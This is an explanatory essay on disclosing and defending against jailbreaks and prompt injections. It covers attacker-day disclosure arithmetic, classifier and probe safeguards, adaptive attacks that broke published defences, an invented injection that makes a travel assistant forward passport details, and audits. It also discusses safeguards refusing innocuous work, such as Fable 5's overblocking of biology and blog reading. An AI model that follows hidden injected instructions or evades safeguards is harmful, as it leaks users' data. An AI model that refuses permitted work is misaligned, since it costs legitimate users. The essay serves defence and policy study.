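The best measurements of how publishing vulnerabilities affects patching come from ordinary software. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure made vendors release patches faster. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched a vulnerability was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the vulnerability was public. If the chance of a patch stays constant from day to day, disclosure would cut an average wait of 60 days to about 24. Vendors also responded faster to more severe vulnerabilities, and more slowly to those not disclosed by CERT, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure.

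Patches can attract attackers too. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that patching a vulnerability that was already public reduced attacks on it, while patching a secret one caused a spike in attacks, followed by a gradual decline. Attackers probably studied the patch to find the flaw, then targeted people who had not installed it. This risk is much greater for AI agents that customers run on their own computers than for a chatbot on the developer's servers, where customers have nothing to install and attackers can't inspect the repair.

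Full publication also changes when attacks happen. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares software vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed fully with ones they disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the potential targets, but did not change the total number of attacks. The effect was greater when many other vulnerabilities came out at about the same time, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders. Researchers who can choose a publication date should therefore avoid weeks when the developer is already dealing with several other reports.

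The 2006 study also found that attacks on secret vulnerabilities rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. It followed vulnerabilities before and after they became public, while the study that found full disclosure speeds up attacks compared two ways of making them public. These seemingly contradictory results could both hold if publication eventually helps defenders and the extra detail in a full disclosure gives attackers a head start.

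### How often others find the same flaw

Keeping a weakness secret is safer if nobody else is likely to find it. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that 12.7% had been reported independently by more than one person. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1% to 9%. Herr told CyberScoop that one of the earlier studies, by the research organisation RAND, had actually examined how long a secret vulnerability stays secret.

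For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. Heartbleed, for example, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for about three years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. But the first month may look especially risky partly because vendors fix many flaws soon afterwards, which leaves nothing to rediscover.

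All these figures include only people who reported what they found. A criminal who finds a flaw and uses it secretly isn't counted, so the true rate of rediscovery is probably higher.

AI tools may have further raised the rate at which different people find the same flaw, because many people now point similar models at the same code. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program he works on, are reported more than once. Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat had described separate groups using language models and reporting the same flaw while it was still secret. Another contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* disagreed, having reported about a dozen flaws to one major project without hearing that any was a duplicate. Bagnall's figure is one developer's impression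 and a dozen reports is a small sample, so neither can settle the question.

None of these rates applies directly to jailbreaks, because it is harder to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Two people may use completely different wording to exploit the same weakness, or similar wording to exploit different ones. A useful study would check whether a fix for the first jailbreak also stops the second, and count them as one discovery if it does.

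### Counting attacker-days

A simple calculation can help a researcher compare publishing a technique with reporting it privately. An attacker-day is one day on which one attacker can use the technique. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten attackers already know a jailbreak and that publishing it would immediately raise the number to 60. Publication would also embarrass the developer into fixing the problem within 30 days, whereas a private report would usually bring a fix in 60 days.

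| What happens | Attackers | Days until the fix | Attacker-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher publishes at once | 60 | 30 | 1,800 |
| The researcher reports privately and the developer responds | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| The researcher reports privately and the developer ignores it for a year | 10 | 365 | 3,650 |

Reporting privately is three times as good as publishing immediately if the developer acts on the report, and about twice as bad if the developer ignores it. Each day of silence adds ten attacker-days, for a total of 1,800 after 180 days. Beyond that point, immediate publication would have been better.

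More generally, if $K$ attackers already know the technique, $P$ would know it after publication, and publication brings a fix in $T$ days, silence becomes worse than immediate publication after

$$\frac{P \times T}{K}$$

days. If 40 attackers already knew the jailbreak, this would be 60 × 30 / 40, or 45 days. The 60-day private fix would then cost 2,400 attacker-days and be worse than publishing at once. Much therefore depends on how many attackers already know, which is usually the number that researchers know least about.

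Rediscovery also shortens the time before silence becomes worse than publication. Suppose ten attackers know the jailbreak at first and another finds it every three days. A 60-day private fix then results in about 1,200 attacker-days of exposure instead of 600, and silence becomes worse after about 78 days instead of 180.

The result is different if no fix is possible, as with a jailbreak of an open-weight model. Over a year, publication would result in 60 × 365, or 21,900, attacker-days, compared with 3,650 for silence. The gap would grow by 50 attacker-days every day, so in this calculation silence never becomes the worse choice.

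The calculation doesn't apply to hidden instructions that hijack an open-weight email agent. Once the people running the agent know about the problem, they can require approval for everything it sends, and a researcher can usually warn them without publishing instructions that work.

Attacker-days don't account for who the attackers are or what they can get from the model. Ten professional criminals may do more harm than 50 curious amateurs, and a day of access to biological weapons advice is worse than a day of access to rude jokes. Using the count also means assuming that more attackers cause more harm, but in the study of full disclosure, attacks came earlier without increasing in total. If jailbreaks behave the same way, the figure of 1,800 overstates the harm from publication. The calculation is still useful because two researchers who disagree can use it to identify which number they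 disagree about.

### Setting a deadline

A researcher seldom knows in advance whether a developer will respond. One solution is to report privately and promise to publish after a fixed time. With a 60-day deadline in the example, a developer that responds in time costs 600 attacker-days. One that doesn't respond costs 600 before the deadline and another 1,800 after publication, or 2,400 in total. If $q$ is the chance that the developer responds in time, the expected cost is

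$$600q + 2{,}400(1-q)$$

which is below 1,800 whenever $q$ is more than one third. The researcher should therefore try a private report first unless the developer is quite likely to ignore it.

Carrying out the threat to publish is a harder decision. By day 60, the first 600 attacker-days have already happened, and publishing adds 1,800 more. Waiting adds only ten a day, so publishing reduces harm only if the fix would otherwise take more than another 180 days. If the developer has shown the researcher a nearly finished repair, publishing on schedule would be foolish. But if researchers always gave way, developers would learn to ignore deadlines. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats the protected period before publication as a way to influence how quickly and how well vendors write their patches. On this view, some of a deadline's benefit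 comes from cases where the researcher never has to publish before the fix is ready.

Bounty agreements that forbid publication without the developer's consent remove this pressure. In the example, a researcher who had signed one could not stop the total from rising by ten a day.

Transluce, a nonprofit AI evaluator, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that sets a flexible deadline for publishing security vulnerabilities. Transluce generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days, but it can agree to a longer delay if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also tell other companies whose systems may share the vulnerability.

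The policy sets no fixed disclosure period for most problems in a model's behaviour. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about flaws such as flattery, manipulation or hate speech. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. This is sensible, because knowing that a chatbot encourages self-harm helps a parent choosing one for a teenager and is of almost no use to a criminal.

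Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition of a security vulnerability also requires a specific and feasible fix. No such fix exists for copies of an open-weight model that are already in circulation. For such cases, the policy has an exception that lets Transluce withhold information likely to do more harm than good, and it specifically mentions open-weight models.

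Other exceptions allow Transluce to remove private data, to honour binding confidentiality agreements, and to keep some attacks secret so that it can test the fix later. The most debatable exception lets it skip the warning if a developer has retaliated against researchers or offers no safe harbour. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers well, and protects Transluce from threats before it can publish. But much of the harm falls on the developer's customers, who aren't responsible for its legal policy. Transluce could instead send the warning through a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

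Sixty days is shorter than the best-known deadline for software, the 90 days popularized by Google's Project Zero. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports the security expert Himanshu Anand's argument that the assumptions behind the 90 days no longer hold. One assumption was that the person who found a bug was probably the only one who knew about it. If AI has made it common for several people to find the same bug, deadlines should be shorter.

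Bagnall accepts part of this argument but adds that AI also makes it easier to work out an attack from a patch or an announcement. Everyone who runs the software therefore needs to patch at about the same time, which takes coordination. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can patch it alone, so a short deadline is more practical for that model than for a program on millions of computers.

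### Publishing only part of a finding

Researchers can also choose how much to publish. Suppose that a general description of the jailbreak, without the working text, would raise the number of attackers from 10 to only 20 but still force the developer to fix it in 30 days. The total would be 600 attacker-days, the same as for a private report that the developer acts on, and the public would learn of the problem sooner. This works only if attackers need the missing details.

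In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an automated attack that worked on safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI. They told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. The companies reproduced it with the institute's help and were working on defences when the paper came out. The paper describes the general method but leaves out the code, the attack text and significant details of the algorithm.

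Davies and colleagues also tested whether they had left out enough detail. They watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper and concluded that this would take substantial further research and development. More researchers should run this kind of test, because people who know a method well are bad at judging what a stranger could work out. But the paper doesn't give the number of engineers or how long they tried, so readers can't tell how difficult the task was. The result may also go out of date as AI tools get better at filling in missing steps.

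The institute published before a complete fix existed. Davies and colleagues say the attack exploits a basic property of the safeguards, so a patch wouldn't remove the problem and waiting for one could have delayed publication indefinitely. They add that capable attackers are probably exploring similar ideas, and that defenders need to learn that checking each conversation separately isn't enough. The last reason is the strongest, because it gives defenders something specific to change. The claim about attackers is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence for it.

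Researchers should consider what each item they release could produce, because withholding attack prompts does less good if they release a tool that can write more. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) withheld the attack prompts used in *ADVERSA*, a study of three leading models, but released the rest of the experimental material, including a large language model the author had trained to write attacks without refusing. Someone who wants a new attack may find that model more useful than a list of old ones. The added danger may have been modest, since the attacks succeeded in only four of 15 conversations.

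*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate set of controls. MLCommons, a group of companies and universities that designs tests for AI, tried known jailbreaks on eight open-weight models and found that the average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The group then decided separately about each kind of information.

| Information | Who can see it |
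|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade, and how much its safety fell under attack | Everyone |
| Results for each type of harm and each category of attack, averaged over all the models | Everyone |
| Scoring rules and measured error rates | Everyone |
| Each model's results for a particular type of harm | Authorised reviewers |
| The attack prompts, templates and code | Authorised reviewers |

Maple and colleagues give three reasons for withholding material. Attackers could use the prompts, and developers could train their models to pass the published tests without making them safer. The third reason is accuracy, since the test had only 24 basic prompts for each type of harm and the software that judged the answers made more errors than MLCommons wanted. A table naming the worst model for weapons advice, for example, might have named the wrong one.

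Accuracy is the most convincing of the three arguments for withholding each model's results. All eight models are open-weight, so an attacker can download them and find the weakest without MLCommons' help. Withholding the results delays that attacker somewhat, but it leaves buyers who can't run such tests without a comparison.

MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. Child safety experts advised that results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish them, despite the disturbing subject, once it can state the margin of error. For weapons capable of mass casualties, it expects to keep publishing only averages across models.

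Limited release makes findings harder to check. MLCommons keeps full records for authorised auditors and researchers, but Maple and colleagues mention only one review of the attack code, by an MLCommons member organisation. A reviewer with no connection to MLCommons would reassure outsiders more.

### Impact statements

Some papers contain an impact statement, a short passage about the good and harm the research could do. The arguments in it are often familiar. In 2019, the case for releasing Grover was that malicious people could easily build their own model, that defenders need to understand an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy doesn't work. Seven years later, Davies and colleagues made the first two arguments more cautiously in their impact statement. Both could be true of almost any attack, so readers need evidence that they are true of the one in the paper.

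Researchers would do better to draft an impact statement before their experiments start and revise it as results come in. If they write it just before submitting the paper, they can still decide to withhold code, but they can't go back and warn a developer six weeks earlier. To find out whether requiring impact statements changes what researchers do, a conference could compare papers from before and after the rule. It could check how many researchers warned the affected developers, how long they waited, and whether they tested what a stranger could reproduce.

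A useful statement covers the following points.

- The worst realistic use of the finding, and who would be capable of it.
- What attackers can already do without the paper, with evidence.
- Whom the researchers told and when, what those recipients changed, and whether the attack still works.
- What the paper leaves out, and how a trustworthy outsider can check the results anyway.
- What would make the researchers release more, or less.

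A hidden instruction could trick the travel agency's assistant into forwarding passport details. A vague impact statement about this weakness might read as follows.

> Our findings could be misused, but we believe raising awareness will help the community build safer systems. We have followed responsible disclosure practices.

Nobody could check any of this. A specific version, with invented details, would be longer but much more informative.

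> Anyone who can email one of the agency's customers could use this attack to steal the customer's passport details. It worked in 14 of 50 attempts on November 3. Hidden instructions are a well-known problem, but we found no public example that worked on this assistant. We told the agency on November 4. On November 12, it stopped the assistant from sending email without the customer's approval, and the attack then failed in all 200 attempts. The attack also works on a second company's assistant. We told that company on November 12 and will name it on January 11, unless it shows us that a fix is close. We describe the type of attack but withhold the wording. Two engineers who had read only this paper failed to reproduce the attack in five days. CERT/CC has a full copy of our evidence.

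Readers can usefully dispute the specific version. Five days of work by two engineers is weak evidence about what a criminal group could do in several months. The 200 failures are better evidence, but an attack that still worked 1% of the time would have about a 13% chance of failing 200 times in a row. An agency with a million customers might therefore have good reason to run another thousand attempts before announcing that the problem is fixed.

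## Turning discovered attacks into better defences

In the invented disclosure above, the travel agency stopped the theft of passport details by making its assistant ask customers before sending email. The model behind the assistant would still follow instructions hidden in a hotel's message, so the weakness could cause harm in other products. The model's developer has a harder job because it has to defend against a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has written yet.

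### The defensive cycle

A developer can work through six steps, and will usually have to repeat them.

1. **Reproduce the fault.** Staff run the reported attack many times on the same version of the model. Unless they know how often it worked before a change (14 times in 50, for the travel assistant), they can't tell whether the change helped.
2. **Describe the class it belongs to.** "Instructions in a hotel's email" is too narrow, because the next attacker may use a calendar invitation. A better description is "text from anyone other than the user that tells the agent to send data somewhere".
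3. **Generate varied examples.** These should cover other languages, file types and tasks. They should also include harmless lookalikes, such as a hotel that has a good reason to ask for a passport number. Staff should keep some kinds of example out of training and use them only for testing.
4. **Change the defence.** The developer may retrain the model, add or retrain a classifier, or restrict what the agent can do.
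5. **Test with attackers who know about the change.** Rerunning the original attack shows only that the original attack has stopped working.
6. **Check what ordinary users lose.** An assistant that ignored every email would be perfectly secure against this attack, and useless.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training means generating attacks on a model and training it to respond correctly to them. In symbols, the developer tries to solve

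$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct response, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $A(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that an attacker could use. The loss $L$ measures how bad the model's response is, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the training examples. The attacker picks the version of each input on which the model does worst, and the developer adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the average loss on those versions.

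Suppose a forbidden request can be worded in three ways, and the model's losses on them are 0.1, 0.2 and 4. Ordinary training on the first wording would change the model very little, because the loss there is already low. Adversarial training would train the model on the third, where the loss is highest, then search again for the wording that now has the highest loss. Qi and colleagues describe security in general as this kind of contest, in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

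The method suits images best, because researchers can define $A(x)$ precisely, for example as every version of a picture in which no pixel changes by more than a few percent. For chatbots, nobody can list all the ways to phrase a request. Even for images, the method protects only against the kinds of attack in $A(x)$.

Finding the worst case also takes a lot of computation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that one well-known automated attack takes 500 rounds of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a single short piece of text. Doing this for 10,000 training examples would take over 2.5 billion queries, and developers would have to repeat the search as the model changed. Some developers of defences therefore train on attacks prepared in advance. This takes much less computation, but it drops the search for the worst case, and the model may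 learn to resist only those attacks.

### Defences that later tests broke

Researchers first learned from work on image classifiers how misleading weak tests can be. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting manipulated images. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they showed that several other defences had only disrupted the standard attack software, and failed once an attacker adjusted for this. By 2020 more researchers were trying to test their defences against attacks adapted to them, but Florian Tramèr and colleagues still broke 13 recent defences.

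Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did the same for language models in late 2025. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. For each defence, they chose the attack method that seemed most likely to work, adapted it to the defence and ran it with plenty of computing power. The automated methods repeatedly proposed, scored and refined attacks. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

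| Type of defence | Number tested | How often adapted attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters that look for attacks | 4 | Over 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | 2 | One failed in every case; the other failed 76% of the time, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

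One defence trained on known attacks let through only 2% of the attacks in a standard public test, but the adapted attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Nasr and colleagues warn that defences that let through almost no attacks in public tests are often among the easiest to break.

In a selection of scenarios, the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. This shows that a developer who tests only with software will miss some attacks. It doesn't show that a typical person attacks better than software, because hundreds of people had more chances than one program.

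The study measured whether a well-equipped attacker could break each defence, but not what resources that would take. The automated attacks on filters also used the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial service could hide. The defences may therefore still be useful against less capable attackers, which is why Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one part of a broader defence. But anyone told that a defence is nearly perfect should ask who tried to break it, how long they had and whether they knew how it worked.

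### Safety classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have withstood much longer attacks, although testers have broken some versions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company builds them. Staff first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For instance, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes many requests and replies for each category, and software translates them, rewords them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks.

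Anthropic trained two classifiers on these examples. One checked each request, and the other scored each reply as the model wrote it, stopping the reply if the score rose too high. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the constitution and generate fresh training examples without waiting for real attacks. The list of permitted subjects is as important as the list of forbidden ones, because without it the classifiers would block too much harmless chemistry.

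Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty that offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. According to its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying, and nobody succeeded. One report looked like a success, but it was due to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged a reply. Testers should therefore attack the whole product as well as the classifier.

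The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less strict version. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, the model alone blocked 14%, and the model with the new classifiers blocked over 95%. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which could have been chance. The classifiers increased the computation needed by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, while the low refusal rate came from the later version, so Sharma and colleagues did not show that one system had both resistance to human attacks and a low refusal rate.

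In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by classifiers. Over a week, 339 people together spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader showed participants whether each answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

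In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the older design again and found that many successful attacks scattered or disguised the harmful content so that neither classifier could recognise it. For the next version, they therefore built a classifier that checks each reply together with the request that led to it. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they then used a small classifier to screen every exchange and sent only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

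The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combined the two scores.

| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
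|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and reply | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Reply checked together with request | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak.

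The saving in computation is large and convincing. The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few weaknesses. If the final system had been no better than the oldest, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the older system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new design.

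Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, published a month after the paper on the final version, also worked on Anthropic's safeguards. These results fit with those of Nasr and colleagues better than they first appear to. A determined attacker can probably break any current classifier, but a good one can increase the time this takes from minutes to weeks, giving the developer time to notice the attempt.

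### Updating a defence from a few examples

If every defence eventually fails, the speed of repair matters a great deal. In an approach that researchers call rapid response, the developer watches for new jailbreaks. When one appears, a language model writes many variations on it to train a classifier. This automates the third and fourth steps of the defensive cycle.

Alwin Peng, Julian Michael and colleagues tested five such methods in 2024. Given just one example of each jailbreaking strategy, the best method, which used a classifier, cut the success rate of further attacks using those strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of attacks that differed more from the examples by a factor of more than 15. Developers need varied examples because the classifier was less effective against these less familiar attacks.

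Faster repair could greatly reduce exposure. In the earlier example, fixing the published jailbreak in two days instead of 30 would cut exposure from 1,800 attacker-days to 120.

However, rapid response can't help until somebody notices the attack. A jailbreak that its inventor uses sparingly and never posts could work for months, so the method depends on good monitoring and on reporting channels that people are willing to use. A hurried update can also block too much, as Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 did. Developers could release such an update at once, but should treat it as temporary until they have finished the last two steps of the cycle.

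### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request, and the system blocks the request if its score reaches a threshold that the developer sets. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. The safety margin is the set of harmless or nearly harmless requests that the developer knowingly blocks in order to catch more harmful ones.

The margin also reduces the effect of a small jailbreak, which may unlock only material in the margin. Anthropic says the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this kind.

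The drawbacks of a wide margin are easy to underestimate because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and the developer can choose between two settings.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests detected | 99% | 99.9% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.5% | 2% |
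| Harmful requests missed per day | 1 | 0.1 |
| Harmless requests blocked per day | About 50,000 | About 200,000 |

The wide margin stops about one more harmful request a day and blocks about 150,000 more harmless ones. If each wrongly blocked request wastes ten cents' worth of somebody's time, the extra blocks cost $15,000 a day, so the wide margin is worth having only if a missed harmful request does more than about $16,700 of damage on average. A request for an insulting poem does not do that much damage, but a request for help with a biological weapon might. Even a one in a million chance of contributing to an outbreak that cost $100 billion amounts to $100,000 of expected damage.

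Fable 5 had an unusually wide margin at its launch. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it handed over to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified blocks, so false alarms affected an even smaller share. But the burden was uneven, and an average over all users can hide that one profession can hardly use the product. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who complained that Fable rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

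Safeguards can also distort measurements of a model's abilities. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th, when safeguards affected independent testing. Buyers who want help with science need the lower score, but estimating what the model could do after a successful jailbreak requires the higher one.

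A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but this lets more harmful requests through. Improving the classifier can reduce false alarms without that effect. In August, Anthropic mainly tried to improve the classifier for biology, where Fable 5 had originally blocked almost everything. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this cut the number of biology requests handed to a weaker model by about 85%. Students and doctors benefited most, while the system continued to block professional work in fields such as virology. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but doesn't give figures for how many it missed before and after the change. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85%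 reduction came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a narrower safety margin.

Anthropic also tried hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards from users. The company said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and cause few false alarms. Within days of the launch, Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made the safeguard visible. Hiding it may have slowed attackers a little, but neither customers nor honest testers could tell when it had affected their work.

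### Monitoring, accounts, weights and permissions

A classifier usually has to judge a request within moments and without information about who sent it. Later monitoring can use more information, which is one reason Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* adds that the company also uses the data to reduce false alarms. Anthropic says it logs every time an employee views this data, which partly addresses the worry about testers' and customers' secrets.

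Acting against an account is fairer when it is based on a pattern of blocked requests. With the narrow margin above, the system blocks about 50,000 requests a day and only 99 of them are harmful, so banning people for a single blocked request would mean acting on about 500 harmless requests for every harmful one. Someone who sends 20 ordinary requests a day would set off a false alarm about once every ten days, while an attacker who makes 100 attempts in an afternoon would set off about 99 alarms. But a hospital's security team might also set off dozens, so staff need to check the context before closing an account, and verified access can spare such teams much of the trouble.

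All these layers depend on the developer's control of the model's weights, or parameters. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any classifiers, monitoring or accounts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve companies have published policies for managing severe risks, and lists information security among the measures such policies cover. Developers can protect the weights by giving few employees access to them and limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold them.

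For agents, the most dependable layer of defence is often a limit on what they are allowed to do, because it works even when nobody recognises the attack. Many of the prompt injections that got past the filters in Nasr and colleagues' study looked like ordinary office messages. The travel assistant has to read email from strangers, but it doesn't need to send passport details to addresses they supply, so the agency could let it send those details only to hotels the customer has booked. Asking the customer to approve each message is weaker, since people who see the same question ten times a day tend to click yes. If half of them did so without reading, an attack that had worked 28% of the time would still work 14% of the time.

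Adding layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, the second and third add nothing. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when a system combined several filters. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, got better results from combining a probe with a separate classifier than from combining two separate classifiers, whose mistakes overlapped more. A developer choosing a new layer should therefore test it on the attacks the existing layers miss.

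### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

Developers and buyers still lack an agreed way to judge whether these defences are good enough, as the GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out. FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards, set out in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a defined set can reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

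To test this, FAR.AI combines publicly known techniques, some at random and some on the advice of an experienced attacker. A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas of harm. The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, like those Nasr and colleagues used. Timm and colleagues therefore say that a model can pass without being secure, but that failing shows its developer has neglected defences already in use elsewhere. The software that judges the answers also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, so a pass is slightly weaker evidence than it looks.

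The report recommends several layers and describes them as a low-cost way to meet the standard.

| Layer | What it does | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and replies | Block harmful text, taking the whole conversation into account | Anthropic introduced classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI a layered system with ChatGPT agent that July |
| Monitoring of internal activity | Detects harmful content while the model is producing it | Anthropic ran its probe on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 |
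| Monitoring of reasoning | Looks for harmful plans in the working that users don't see | Timm and colleagues cite research but name no product |
| Training on whose instructions take priority | Stops a user's message from overriding the developer's rules | Timm and colleagues cite research but name no product |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood these attacks, which Timm and colleagues attribute to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. That explanation is plausible, but the companies also differ in other ways, and outsiders can't switch off one layer of defence at a time to see which ones matter. Defences can also improve in one area without improving in others. Grok 4.5 resisted all the combinations that had unlocked biological topics in version 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as before in the other four areas.

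### What remains possible for open-weight models

Most of these layers are outside the model, so people who download an open-weight model can run it without them. Timm and colleagues note that such users can also interfere with how the model produces its answers. Customers of a hosted service normally can't do this. Honest users can still protect themselves. For example, a company that builds an email agent on an open-weight model can add its own filters and restrict the agent's permissions. The model's developer can help by releasing a suitable classifier with the model.

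To hinder misuse, the developer has to act before releasing the model. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for an attacker to extract. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted further training on as many as 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering protects poorly against an attacker who already has the right documents. The models were also small. Filtering would be harder for hacking, because attackers need largely the same knowledge as good programmers.

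The developer should also test the model after modifying it as an attacker could, by removing its safeguards and training it further on harmful material. If that version gives too much uplift, the developer can keep the weights private and offer the model through its own servers, where it can still add defences later.

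## Auditing models regularly

A safeguard that worked at launch can stop working when the developer updates the model, someone switches off a filter, or an attacker invents a new technique. Developers and their customers therefore need audits, which are structured checks against stated criteria by people who can report unwelcome results. Red teamers can stop once they have broken in, but auditors must also record what they tried, what would have counted as a failure, and, if they found no failures, how much that result means.

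### Planning an audit

An audit needs a claim that testing could prove false. "Our assistant is secure" is too vague to test. The travel agency from the earlier examples could instead ask auditors to test the claim that no stranger's email can make its assistant send passport details to an address the customer hasn't approved. The agency and the auditors should agree on the rest of the plan before testing starts.

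| What to settle | A plan for the travel assistant |
|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the product with invented customers, plus its standing instructions and logs |
| Auditor | A firm that had no part in building the assistant, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result |
| Effort | Three experienced attackers for ten working days, who may adapt their attacks to the assistant's replies |
| Failure | A passport number reaches an unapproved address, even once |
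| Who sees the result | The agency and the model's developer see everything; the public sees a summary within 60 days, whatever the result |
| When to repeat | After a change to the model, filters or permissions, after a relevant new attack, and at least every six months |

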